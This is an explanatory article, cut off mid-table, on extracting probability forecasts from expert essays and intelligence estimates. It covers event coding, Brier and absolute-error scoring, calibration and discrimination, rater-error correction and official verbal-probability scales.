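# Extracting probability forecasts from essays, interviews and other unstructured expert opinion

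## What has to be recovered from a text, and how a forecast is scored

Experts publish most of their views about the future as prose, in essays, interviews, annual outlooks and intelligence assessments. To extract a probability forecast from such a text, a reader has to identify a possible future event, decide what would count as it happening, and estimate how likely the author thought it was, as a number between 0 and 1. Researchers do this mainly to find out how accurate experts are, because they can't score a forecast without all three. They sometimes also use published opinion to make new forecasts.

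Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis, wrote in its outlook for 2006 that the crisis over Iran's nuclear program "likely will result in a negotiated settlement, with Tehran eventually backing down". *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) uses a shortened form of this line to show why such forecasts are hard to score. The event is indefinite, because a settlement could be read as Iran backing down, the other side backing down, or a success for everyone. The forecast also gives no numerical probability, and in one experiment the paper cites, people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Nor does it give a deadline. Iran concluded a nuclear agreement with six powers in July 2015, which is far too late for an outlook on 2006 but may still count as "eventually".

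The forms that Lehner's team gave its readers, *Reader Instructions*, show one way to make the sentence checkable. The team split it into two events, a negotiated settlement and Iran backing down, and added "in 2006" to each. Adding the date also changes the forecast. An analyst who is 70% sure that Iran will give way eventually may be only 20% sure that it will do so by the end of 2006.

A text can lack any one of these elements while supplying the others. The January 2006 column *US Headed for Confrontation With Iran* called a confrontation "inevitable", which is about the highest probability words can express, but "confrontation" covers anything from a diplomatic quarrel to an air war. In the magazine Policy Options, the psychologist David Mandel quotes intelligence analysts who wrote numbers. One rated it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide on an offensive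 war within six months, which is a nearly complete forecast. Another was "almost certain [9/10]" that distrust would keep a relationship of convenience from growing into a stronger alliance. That forecast has a number but no deadline, and it doesn't define "stronger".

People who write forecasting documents have strongly defended their imprecise wording to Lehner and colleagues. "Backing down" expresses compactly that a government accepts less than it said it wanted, and a more precisely defined event might lose that meaning. Many also think that a number suggests a precision they do not have. These are fair points about writing, but imprecise wording makes it hard for a reader to check later whether the forecast was right. Lehner and colleagues also expect forecasters to misremember what they meant, recalling "fair chance" as a low probability if the event did not occur and a high one if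 it did.

### Kinds of forecast statement

An explicit forecast states without qualification that an event will happen. Stratfor's analysts wrote, for example, that the Iranian dispute "will make its way to the United Nations Security Council". A hedged forecast adds a verbal probability, as when the same analysts gave the cleric Mesbah Yazdi "a fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts, the body that appoints Iran's supreme leader. The event is definite and its date is that of the election, so the reader only has to work out what probability "a fair chance" means.

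Conditional forecasts cause more trouble. A 2006 US National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism judged that the rapid loss of key leaders "probably would cause the group to fracture into smaller groups", the group being al-Qaeda and its merged Iraqi network. Write A for the loss of leaders and B for the fracture. The probability of B is

P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) + P(B if not A) × P(not A)

and the sentence gives the reader only P(B if A). The team's coding protocol, *Rules for Composing Event Statements* (2011), has the coder write A and B as two separate, unconditional statements and label A hypothetical. B then drops out of the accuracy study because it depends on a hypothetical event. The protocol also contains a separate test of the causal claim. The claim counts as accurate if A and B both occur, inaccurate if A occurs without B, irrelevant if B occurs without A, and accurate again if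 neither occurs. That last rule looks too generous, since an author could earn full marks for any number of claims about events that never came. How coders treat conditions matters for the results. A study of pundits at Hamilton College found that conditional predictions came true less often than others, which may partly reflect conditions that never arose.

Implicit forecasts have no forecasting verb. Stratfor mentioned Sudan "with its plans to double oil output" by the end of 2006, and the coders turned this into the statement that Sudan will double its output, although reporting a plan is not the same as predicting that it will succeed. An intelligence estimate on Iraq described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven. When Lehner and colleagues asked three readers how probable the authors thought the haven's elimination was, they answered 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. The readers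 presumably agreed that Turkey was determined, but they had to guess whether the authors expected it to succeed.

Authors also report other people's views. In its 2006 forecast for Iran, the defense publisher Jane's described a consensus among Western diplomats that hope of Iranian moderates bringing about a rapprochement with Washington was "long gone". A reader who infers from this that Jane's gave rapprochement a low probability must assume that its analysts shared the diplomats' view. The tone suggests they did, but Jane's did not say so explicitly.

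Warnings and wishes are borderline forecasts. A warning draws attention to a danger, often one that the author thinks improbable. Jane's called pre-emptive strikes on Iranian nuclear sites during 2006 "a real possibility, with Israel likely to take the lead". This wording is also easy to misread, because "likely" applies only if strikes take place. If "a real possibility" means 30% and "likely" means 70%, the probability that Israel leads a strike in 2006 is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, so a reader who records 70% is badly wrong. An example of a wish is the terrorism estimate's statement that greater pluralism in Muslim-majority nations "would alleviate some of the grievances" that jihadists exploit. The coding rules turn this into the event statement that there will be greater pluralism between April 2006 and April 2007, a prediction that the estimate does not contain. The rules include a label for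 policy recommendations, but the coder has to notice that one is present.

Many forecasts can be lost at the coding stage. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could code only 2,013 (56%) of them.

### From text to probability

Every method follows roughly the same steps. Someone selects the texts, and so whose views will count. A coder or a program then finds the forecast events and separates them from description and from statements about the past. This is harder than looking for "will". Saha and Jatowt (2025) point out in *Wisdom of the Crowds in Forecasting* that "Carol has decided to open a new bakery" is about the future although its verb is in the past. Next, the coder gives each event a time span and wording that a stranger can understand without the original text. A reader or a model assigns the probability,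 which should be the author's and not the reader's own. If several readers judged one text, or several experts wrote about one event, the analyst combines the figures. Finally, people who have not seen the forecast check whether the event occurred, and the analyst computes a score.

Errors made early in this sequence affect every later step. Saha and Jatowt propose that a coder record the event and its date, the author's conditions, reasons and expression of certainty, the type of document, the credibility of the source and the date of writing. These details are easy to get wrong, as their own example shows. It is a statement that Japan's central bank "will try to increase the value of Yen after October", depending on interest rates in the United States. They record the event as an increase in the yen's value and treat "will try to" as a sign of moderate plausibility. But a bank can be certain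 to try and still fail, so the attempt and the increase are two events with different probabilities. "After October" also gives the start of the period but not its end.

### The scores

Once each event has a probability p and an outcome y, where y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, scoring is simple arithmetic. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |p − y|

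Both scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Lehner and colleagues report the mean absolute error because it is easy to understand. They don't claim that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and it isn't one. If someone believes that an event has a 70% chance and states a probability p, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. The expected squared error, 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², is lowest at p = 0.7. A coder extracting forecasts could therefore improve an author's mean absolute error by reading every "likely" as a certainty, as long as more than half of those events occurred.

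Brier scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the score has more than one version. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no event, this gives double the score of the single-event version, which counts only the squared error for the event itself. Always answering 50% earns 0.50 on Brier's scale and 0.25 on the single-event scale.

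The Brier score mixes two different virtues. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe calibration as the match between stated probabilities and long-run frequencies, and discrimination as the habit of giving higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. To measure them, sort the forecasts into groups that share a probability. Let group k contain nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, of which a fraction fₖ came true, and let b be the fraction of all N events that occurred. Then

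Calibration index = (1/N) Σ nₖ (fₖ − pₖ)²

Discrimination index = (1/N) Σ nₖ (fₖ − b)²

Brier score = calibration index − discrimination index + b(1 − b)

A low calibration index and a high discrimination index are good. The last term, b(1 − b), depends only on the events. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the other two terms by supposing that every stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed in its group. The calibration index is the resulting improvement in the Brier score, and the discrimination index is the margin by which these corrected forecasts beat stating b every time. Meteorologists call the two properties reliability and resolution, respectively, and the term "resolution" is now used outside meteorology too. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) asks a language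 model to attend to "calibration" and "resolution". Resolution in this sense is unrelated to resolving a question, which means deciding whether the event occurred.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 70% and seven of them occur. Each event that occurs contributes 0.3², or 0.09, and each of the other three contributes 0.7², or 0.49, so the Brier score is (0.63 + 1.47)/10 = 0.21. All ten forecasts fall in one group, with p and f both at 0.7, so the calibration index is zero, which is perfect. But b is also 0.7, so the discrimination index is zero too, because the forecaster gave no indication of which seven events were more likely to occur. The table compares this forecaster with three others who face the same ten events.

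| Forecast for the ten events | Brier score | Mean absolute error | Calibration index | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for all | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100% for all | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% for the seven that occur, 20% for the rest | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 0.21 |

The forecaster in the last row is slightly worse calibrated than the one in the first row but much more useful. The second-to-last row shows the flaw in mean absolute error, which scores certainty on every question as better than honest 70% forecasts.

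The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always restore reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. If a coder translates an author's "likely" as 80% and such events occur 65% of the time, an analyst with enough past cases can change the 80% to 65%. But if the author used "likely" for everything, or a summary replaced both "almost certain" and "likely" with one word, relabeling cannot separate the more probable events from the less probable ones.

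Judging calibration requires enough past cases. A group with a single event has an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so even an ideal forecaster looks miscalibrated in it. Averages of several readers' figures also rarely coincide, so the analyst has to round them into groups. Siegert explains that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original Brier score. Five of the fourteen documents that Lehner and colleagues examined yielded six scored events or fewer. One essay will almost never contain enough events to judge its author's calibration, so analysts have to pool many texts.

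### Asking experts directly

The standard of comparison is structured elicitation, in which the organizer defines the event and sets the deadline in advance, and the expert gives a probability.

- In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds.
- The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", asks each expert for a private estimate with a lower and an upper bound, then for a discussion with the others, then for a second private estimate, which the organizer averages with the rest.
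- Roger Cooke's method asks experts to state ranges for quantities, including some whose true values the organizer already knows, and gives more weight to those who do well on the known ones.
- A forecasting tournament asks for probabilities on many questions with fixed resolution criteria, and for revisions as the news changes.

The tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, was especially demanding. Merkle and Hartman write that competitors had to give a forecast every day on every open question until the event occurred or time ran out. One question was whether China and North Korea would enter a substantial military conflict during 2014. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports that 743 participants in a tournament made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events in two years, or about 750 for each event.

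Such data are hard to compare with published prose because tournament organizers choose the questions, while authors choose what to write about. Lehner and colleagues observe that Philip Tetlock's fourteen years of research on political experts used only questions the researchers had written, not the forecasts those experts published. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, came closer to ordinary practice by scoring forecasts that analysts had made in their daily work, but these analysts, unlike most authors, had been willing to put a number next to the word expressing probability.

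## Human coders who read a document and assign probabilities

In the method that Lehner and colleagues published in 2012, several readers estimate the probability that a document implies for each event, called the imputed probability. Other people, who never see the document, judge whether the event occurred. The analyst then averages the readers' estimates and scores the result as if the document's author had stated it.

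The average of the coders' probabilities describes how readers understand a text, which may differ from what its authors meant. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, think this average fairly represents how intelligence customers would interpret a report. They conclude that a sentence was largely meaningless as a forecast if readers assign it widely different probabilities.

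### Turning sentences into event statements

A coder first writes out every present or future event that the document mentions. Under the *Rules for Composing Event Statements*, one sentence of the 2006 National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism became four statements. According to that sentence, American-led efforts had damaged al-Qaeda's leadership and disrupted its operations, but the group would remain the greatest threat from any single organization to the United States and its interests abroad. The damage and the disruption are current events, which the accuracy study leaves out. The other two statements are forecasts that, between April 2006 and April 2007, al-Qaeda will pose the greatest threat to the United States at home and that it will pose the greatest threat to American interests abroad. Each statement has to make sense alone, so the coder repeats the shared words in both.

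The coder removes every expression of likelihood. For example, the claim that new jihadist cells were "increasingly likely to emerge" becomes a statement that there will be new cells, with the dates added. The readers have the whole document, so they still see the original hedge when they assign a probability.

Coders leave vague nouns and verbs unchanged. For a phrase such as "seriously damaged", the instruction is "Leave it unclear". Lehner and colleagues wanted to know how accurate the whole document was, and a coder who sharpened or dropped its vaguest forecasts would be scoring a better document than the one its authors published. The drawback is that each reader and each rater must then decide alone what the words mean.

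If a forecast has no clear time period, the coder has to supply one. The 2007 estimate on Iraq was assigned a period of two and a half years, and the terrorism estimate was assigned one year.

Coders also drop some conditions. The terrorism estimate described a growing number of jihadists and said that "if this trend continues" threats would diversify and attacks would increase. It presented the trend as real, so the increase in attacks does not count as a hypothetical event. The coder writes that attacks will increase worldwide, without the "if", and the readers have to allow for the chance that the trend stops. Coders exclude events only if they depend on something hypothetical, on a policy recommendation, or on another event without which the statement makes no sense. According to the rules, coders should not agonize over what is hypothetical, because the label will hardly affect the accuracy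 analysis. That seems optimistic, since the label determines which events the analyst scores.

### Six forecasts about Iraq

Lehner and colleagues illustrate the procedure with six events from the Iraq estimate. The period runs from January 2007 to the middle of 2009.

| Event statement | Three readers | Average | Two raters | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk will violently resist what they see as Kurdish encroachment | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.88 | Yes, don't know | 0.12 |
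| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence | 0.80, 0.85, blank | 0.83 | No, don't know | 0.83 |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of stability | 0.80, 0.85, blank | 0.83 | Yes, don't know | 0.17 |
| Syria will provide a safe haven for expatriate Iraqi Baathists | 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.85 | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Syria will do too little to stop foreign jihadists entering Iraq | 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.85 | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
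| Turkey will eliminate the Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes, no | Not scored |

The coders took the two statements about outside actors from one sentence, in which the authors wrote that outsiders were "not likely to be a major driver of violence or the prospects for stability". They kept the "not", so the readers judged how probable it was that outsiders would *not* be a major driver. One reader left both rows blank, which readers could do whenever a statement had several possible meanings or seemed to depend on a hypothetical event.

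The readers had little trouble interpreting the phrase "not likely". In their 2010 report, Lehner and colleagues list five readers' numbers for the row on violence, all between 70% and 85%. The raters had much more trouble with the statement. One expert judged it definitely false, and the other could not answer. The report gives this example of a reaction: "What the heck does 'major driver' really mean?"

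Raters work independently on a five-point scale that runs from true, through "not sure, but I tend to think that it occurred" and "I don't know", to false. The analysis treats firm and tentative answers alike; the extra points are meant to encourage raters to commit to an answer. One rater's yes or no is enough to settle a forecast unless the other rater contradicts it. The Turkish forecast is excluded because one rater answered yes and the other no.

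The five scored errors average 0.28. Lehner and colleagues print 0.33, which does not follow from their own rows. Including the Turkish forecast, whose error is 0.50 whatever happened, would raise the average only to 0.32. More than half of the total error comes from the row on violence, and so depends on one expert's opinion of what a major driver is. For calibration, the five forecasts can be grouped at a probability of around 0.85, and four of them (80%) came true.

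The raters see each statement in the past tense and aren't told whether the document predicted the event or its absence. Keeping the original wording partly defeats this precaution, because a rater who reads that outside actors were not a major driver of violence can easily guess what the document predicted.

### The test on fourteen documents

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine Stratfor forecasts, three Jane's documents and the declassified key judgments of the two intelligence estimates. Most of the Stratfor and Jane's material concerned Iran, South Africa and Sudan. The readers were six employees of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the US government. Three read everything. Of these three, two had more than five years' experience in intelligence analysis, and the third had worked on national policy for decades. The other three readers read only the estimates.

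The documents yielded 237 forecast events, and for all but one, most readers were willing to name a probability. The intraclass correlation measures the readers' agreement as the share of variation in their numbers that comes from differences between events, rather than from differences between readers or random noise. It was 0.70 for the 201 events that all three main readers coded, and 0.62 for the 50 events in the estimates that all six coded. These figures are the reliability of a single reader. By the standard formula for averages, the mean of three such readers has a reliability of about 0.88, which is a good reason to use several.

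Averaging readers' probabilities does not remove a tendency they share to read high or low. The readers also differed in how high they read, with one giving an average probability of 0.71 and another 0.62. About 61% of the events that the raters could settle occurred, so the same documents would look overconfident if only the first reader had coded them and about right if only the second had.

The raters determined the outcomes of 187 events, of which 115 occurred and 72 did not. The mean absolute error was 0.356, compared with 0.50 for answering 50% every time. Readers imputed an average probability of 0.74 to events that occurred and 0.52 to events that did not.

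The results look different when the forecasts are grouped by probability. Lehner and colleagues rounded each average to the nearest tenth and counted how many events occurred at each level.

| Imputed probability | Forecasts | Occurred | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| 20% | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 50% | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| 60% | 15 | 7 | 47% |
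| 70% | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| 80% | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| 90% | 51 | 41 | 80% |
| 100% | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The average gap between the first column and the last, weighted by the number of forecasts, is 0.11. The calibration index is 0.018, close to what other researchers have found for experts who gave numbers directly. The largest gaps are at 20% and 50%, where there are few forecasts. If the events were independent, a perfectly calibrated author with the same number of forecasts at each level would show an average gap of about 0.07 by chance alone.

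The forecasts lean slightly toward overconfidence. The 2010 report covers the first ten documents, with 144 scored events. At six of the seven probability levels with at least five forecasts, fewer events occurred than the probability implied. Yet only 4 of the report's 147 forecasts reached 100%, while in a study by Mandel, intelligence analysts who chose their own numbers gave 100% to 159 of 560. Averaging may explain part of the difference, since the average of three readers reaches 100% only if nearly all of them choose it.

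### Why the error was high and the calibration good

Lehner and colleagues blame two reporting biases. The first is that authors leave out obvious predictions, such as that South Africa will still exist in December, because the documents were short, covered difficult subjects and were written for busy policy makers. The documents therefore contain few forecasts near 0% or 100%, which have the smallest errors.

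The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Suppose that an author is perfectly calibrated and prints only forecasts at 75%. Three quarters of the events occur, with an error of 0.25 each, and one quarter do not, with an error of 0.75 each:

Expected absolute error = 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

The expected error for a probability p is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 at 50%, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. Lehner and colleagues imagine a forecaster who assigns probabilities to 100 events but reveals only ten of them, all close to 75%. If the other ninety were at 5% or 95%, the expected error would be 0.12 over all 100 forecasts but 0.375 over the ten revealed.

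Little of the measured error was the authors' fault. By the same formula, even perfectly calibrated forecasts with the mix of probabilities in the table above would have an expected error of 0.32, compared with the 0.356 measured for the documents.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, also argue that it is fair to compare Brier scores only among analysts who work on similar questions. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will score 0.25, and someone who gives a one-in-thirteen chance that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace will average about 0.07, although neither could do better.

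The other reporting bias is that authors write mainly about events they expect to happen. When they mention an improbable event, they may phrase it as something that is likely not to happen, as with the outside actors in Iraq. Of the 187 forecasts, 114 fall between 70% and 90%. Forecasts bunched this closely cannot separate events that occur from events that don't, however good the author's judgment.

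Some of the poor discrimination results from how the statements are worded. A coder could turn "outside actors will not be a major driver of violence", at 0.83, into "outside actors will be a major driver of violence", at 0.17. The error would be the same, but the event would move from the group that did not occur to the group that did, which would change the difference between the two groups' average probabilities. The paper's discrimination index, 0.066, also differs slightly from the standard one. It uses the stated probabilities instead of observed frequencies, so it measures how widely the forecasts were spread, whether or not they were right. The standard formula gives 0.059. Combined with the calibration index, that makes a Brier score of about 0.196, against 0.237 for someone who gave every event a 61% probability, the share that actually occurred, so the documents did contain a modest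 amount of information about which events were more likely.

Lehner and colleagues can think of no reason why the reporting biases would make calibration look better than it is. This is convincing for biases in which forecasts an author chooses to print. If an author prints only 75% forecasts, choosing them by what is known at the time of writing, three quarters of them will still come true if the forecasts are well calibrated. The coding stage is more worrying because events are dropped after their outcomes have occurred. Raters may find it easier to confirm that something happened than to establish that it never did. If so, failed forecasts go unscored more often than successful ones, and the observed frequencies come out too high.

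### Correcting for unreliable ground truth

When two raters both gave an answer, they agreed only 79% of the time. Lehner and colleagues use this figure to estimate how often a single rater is right. Let a be that accuracy, the same for every rater. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

Agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting the agreement to 0.79 gives a = 0.88. If a yes and a no were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule then makes a lone rater's verdict 88% certain and a verdict shared by two raters 98% certain. A stricter rule that accepted only outcomes at least 85% certain therefore produced exactly the same assignments as before, because one rater's verdict already met that threshold.

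Mistakes by raters pull observed frequencies toward 50%. If 75% of a set of events occurred and raters are right 90% of the time, they will record 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. To undo the damage, the analyst reverses the sum:

True frequency = (observed frequency + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

In the Iraq example, the raters agreed in two of the three rows that both answered, which implies a rater accuracy of 79%. Three of the scored forecasts rest on a single rater. Two of those came true, and the correction raises that 67% to 79%. The raters agreed on both Syrian forecasts, and both came true. The correction gives an impossible 108% for these, which the paper records as 100%. The corrected weighted average is 87%, compared with the observed 80%.

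Over the full set, the correction barely changed the overall measures. At the 90% level, where 41 of 51 events occurred, it raised the frequency from 80.4% to 84.2%. Corrections of this kind move frequencies away from 50%. This usually makes forecasters look better calibrated, because most forecasters' events occur less often than stated at the high levels and more often at the low ones.

*Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* (Lehner, 2015) extends the procedure to more than two categories so that it can test software that may be more accurate than the experts who grade it. In the worked example, four raters sort ten cases into four categories and agree on a third of the comparisons, which implies that each is right about half the time. The extended version also uses the ratings to estimate how common each category is, so it no longer has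 to assume that yes and no are equally likely at the start.

It assumes that every case has one correct answer and that raters judge independently. Both assumptions are doubtful for political forecasts. Whether outsiders were a major driver of violence in Iraq may have no single correct answer. Two experts who followed the same newspapers may also share the same mistake, and their agreement would then make them look more accurate than they are. The 88% figure comes only from events that both raters answered, but the analyst also applies it to events that only one could answer. Those events are presumably harder, so a lone rater is probably right less than 88% of the time.

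### Readers who know how things turned out

For eleven of the fourteen documents, the readers assigned probabilities years after the events. They read the forecasts for 2006 in February 2010. If they remembered the outcomes, this may have influenced the probabilities they assigned to phrases such as "a fair chance" and made the documents look more accurate than they were.

Lehner and colleagues checked for this by having the same readers code three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March of that year. If hindsight were helping, the older documents should have scored better, but they scored worse. On average, the readers gave events that occurred a probability 0.15 higher than events that did not when coding the earlier Stratfor forecasts on the same countries, and 0.37 higher when coding the 2011 forecasts. The mean absolute error was 0.38 for the earlier forecasts and 0.31 for the 2011 ones,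 and the calibration gaps were similar, at 0.15 and 0.13.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups contain different kinds of forecast. The 2011 outlook for Sudan includes 14 events that did not occur, and the readers gave them an average probability of only 0.075. Those 14 make up most of the events in the 2011 group that did not occur, and they would have improved its scores whether or not hindsight influenced the readers of the older documents. March 2011 was also rather late for a forecast published in January, since southern Sudan had voted for independence by then.

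The authors do not claim that readers in general are immune to the influence of knowing the outcome, and they recommend including some who know nothing about the subject. Readers' personal opinions can also affect the probabilities they assign. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, calculated a correlation of 0.52 between readers' imputed probabilities and their personal ones in a 2018 follow-up, and noted that nobody had tested whether a reader would give the same number twice.

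### What the method costs and where it fails

Lehner and colleagues requested about 1,400 judgments to obtain 187 scored forecasts. They assigned three readers to every event, three more to the two estimates and two raters to each outcome. Each batch of older documents took two or three months from reading to resolution. The 2011 forecasts took nearly a year because the raters had to wait for the events. The readers were experienced professionals, and at least one subject-matter expert rated the outcomes of each document.

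Friedman and Zeckhauser call the approach clever but "too labor-intensive to apply broadly". They quote the intelligence official Abbot Smith, who thought that scoring nearly twenty years of American estimates would mean going through at least 25,000 judgments. They reply that four people could keep up if each evaluated one judgment a day. With three readers and two raters for each event, the work would take about twenty people. Giving each standard phrase a fixed number would take less work but would ignore the context in which the phrase appears.

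Money does not solve the problem of vague events. The raters assigned no outcome to 50 of the 237 forecasts (21%) because they could not judge them or could not agree. These were presumably among the least clear forecasts, so an author can avoid a bad score by being vague enough. Forecasts that depend on hypothetical events also go unscored, and in a policy document those may matter most to readers.

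Intelligence analysts raised a different objection with Lehner and colleagues. A warning may lead a government to act and so prevent the predicted event. Lehner and colleagues answer that this is a hypothesis to test. Independent judges could sort forecasts into those that clearly influenced events, those that may have done so and those that did not, and researchers could compare the groups. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of the effect in their first ten documents, but eight of those came from commercial publishers, whose forecasts governments have less reason to act on. The problem is smaller for warnings about improbable dangers, because forecasts that give a small chance of war are well calibrated when most of those wars don't happen.

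The study also covers only fourteen documents, nine of them from one company. Lehner and colleagues urge readers not to draw strong conclusions from the comparison of two intelligence estimates with the rest. The 187 events provide less information than 187 independent ones would, because forecasts in the same document tend to succeed or fail together. If Iran's relations with the West improve unexpectedly, for example, half a page of predictions goes wrong at once. For a single document, Lehner and colleagues think a critical review of the reasoning is more useful than a calibration score.

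Researchers who want to compare several sources can instead write one set of well-defined questions and ask readers what each document implies about them, regardless of its wording. Lehner and colleagues suggest this themselves. Every source is then assessed on the same events, so errors and discrimination are comparable and the outcomes are much less open to dispute. But a document's writer may never have considered some of the questions, and the reader then has to work out an answer that is not in the text.

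## Translating words such as "likely" into numbers

Before President Kennedy authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their written report, they told him only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the report, had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

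Stratfor's analysts used the same phrase about Mesbah Yazdi's prospects, and a coder scoring their forecast has to choose between Gray's reading and Kennedy's. The choice can greatly affect the score. For the invasion, which failed, a forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.09, while one of 70% gets 0.49. A coder can look the phrase up on an official scale, use the average from studies of how people read such words, or ask readers what the author meant in that document.

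### Official scales

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

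Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a scale. They first assigned numbers to eleven phrases, but decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence analysts usually have. They started again from the numbers and kept five levels: "almost certain" at 93% (±6 points), "probable" at 75% (±12), "chances about even" at 50% (±10), "probably not" at 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" at 7% (±5). The scale has no term for a 15% chance, because the two lowest ranges leave a gap between 12% and 20%. Kent is also slightly inconsistent about "unlikely", which he lists as a variant of "probably not" but elsewhere equates with 25%.

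Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that writing about an uncertain future could convey only a general sense of the odds. He conceded one of their points, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning of a word however carefully the writer chose it.

US intelligence agencies use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. Its seven bands are "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). Each term has one approved synonym, such as "probable" for "likely". Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because "high confidence" describes the basis for a judgment, not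 the chance of the event.

A coder who takes the middle of the band records "likely" as 67.5%. If the author followed the directive, this is wrong by at most 12.5 points. Stratfor and Jane's had no reason to follow it, and even official documents do not always use their own scale. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, in which the agencies listed fourteen likelihood terms but used none of them in the key judgments. They instead wrote "high confidence" and "moderate confidence", which have no numerical values on the scale.

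Readers don't follow the scale either unless the numbers appear in the text. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability that the authors meant. They then measured how far each person's range overlapped the official one. Someone who answers 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%, shares 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. Without any guidance, the average overlap was 32%. It rose to 66% when the sentence included the official range in brackets, but a link to the full scale or a pop-up note helped little. In an earlier experiment on climate reports, which Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened the linked scale only about one time in eight.

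### Average readings and readings in context

The second approach uses what people usually understand by an expression, rather than what writers were supposed to mean by it. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies.

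Individual people vary much more. In Beyth-Marom's experiment, which Lehner and colleagues cite, "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, cite another study in which it ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. Their own meta-analysis combined 21 studies of 35 expressions and found that, for 29 of them, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The average for "impossible" was 7%, though hardly anyone who calls an event impossible means a probability that high. Nobody can answer below zero, so every stray answer raises the average. Averages therefore make authors who use extreme words look less certain than they were.

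The CIA's David Wark asked intelligence analysts and policy officers what probabilities they attached to such words, and received answers from 240 analysts and 63 officers. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark counts an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fall within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" and "likely" easily met this standard, but "we believe", one of the most common phrases in intelligence writing, did not. Policy officers, who read the reports, also tended to assign lower probabilities than the analysts who wrote them.

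The table compares these sources. The last column shows the bands from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), which are based on the averages in Vogel's meta-analysis.

| Expression | Kent | ODNI | Analysts' most common answer in Wark's survey (share within 10 points) | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 90% (99%) | – |
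| Very likely or highly likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 90% (80%) | 80–90% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 70% (83%) | 55–70% |
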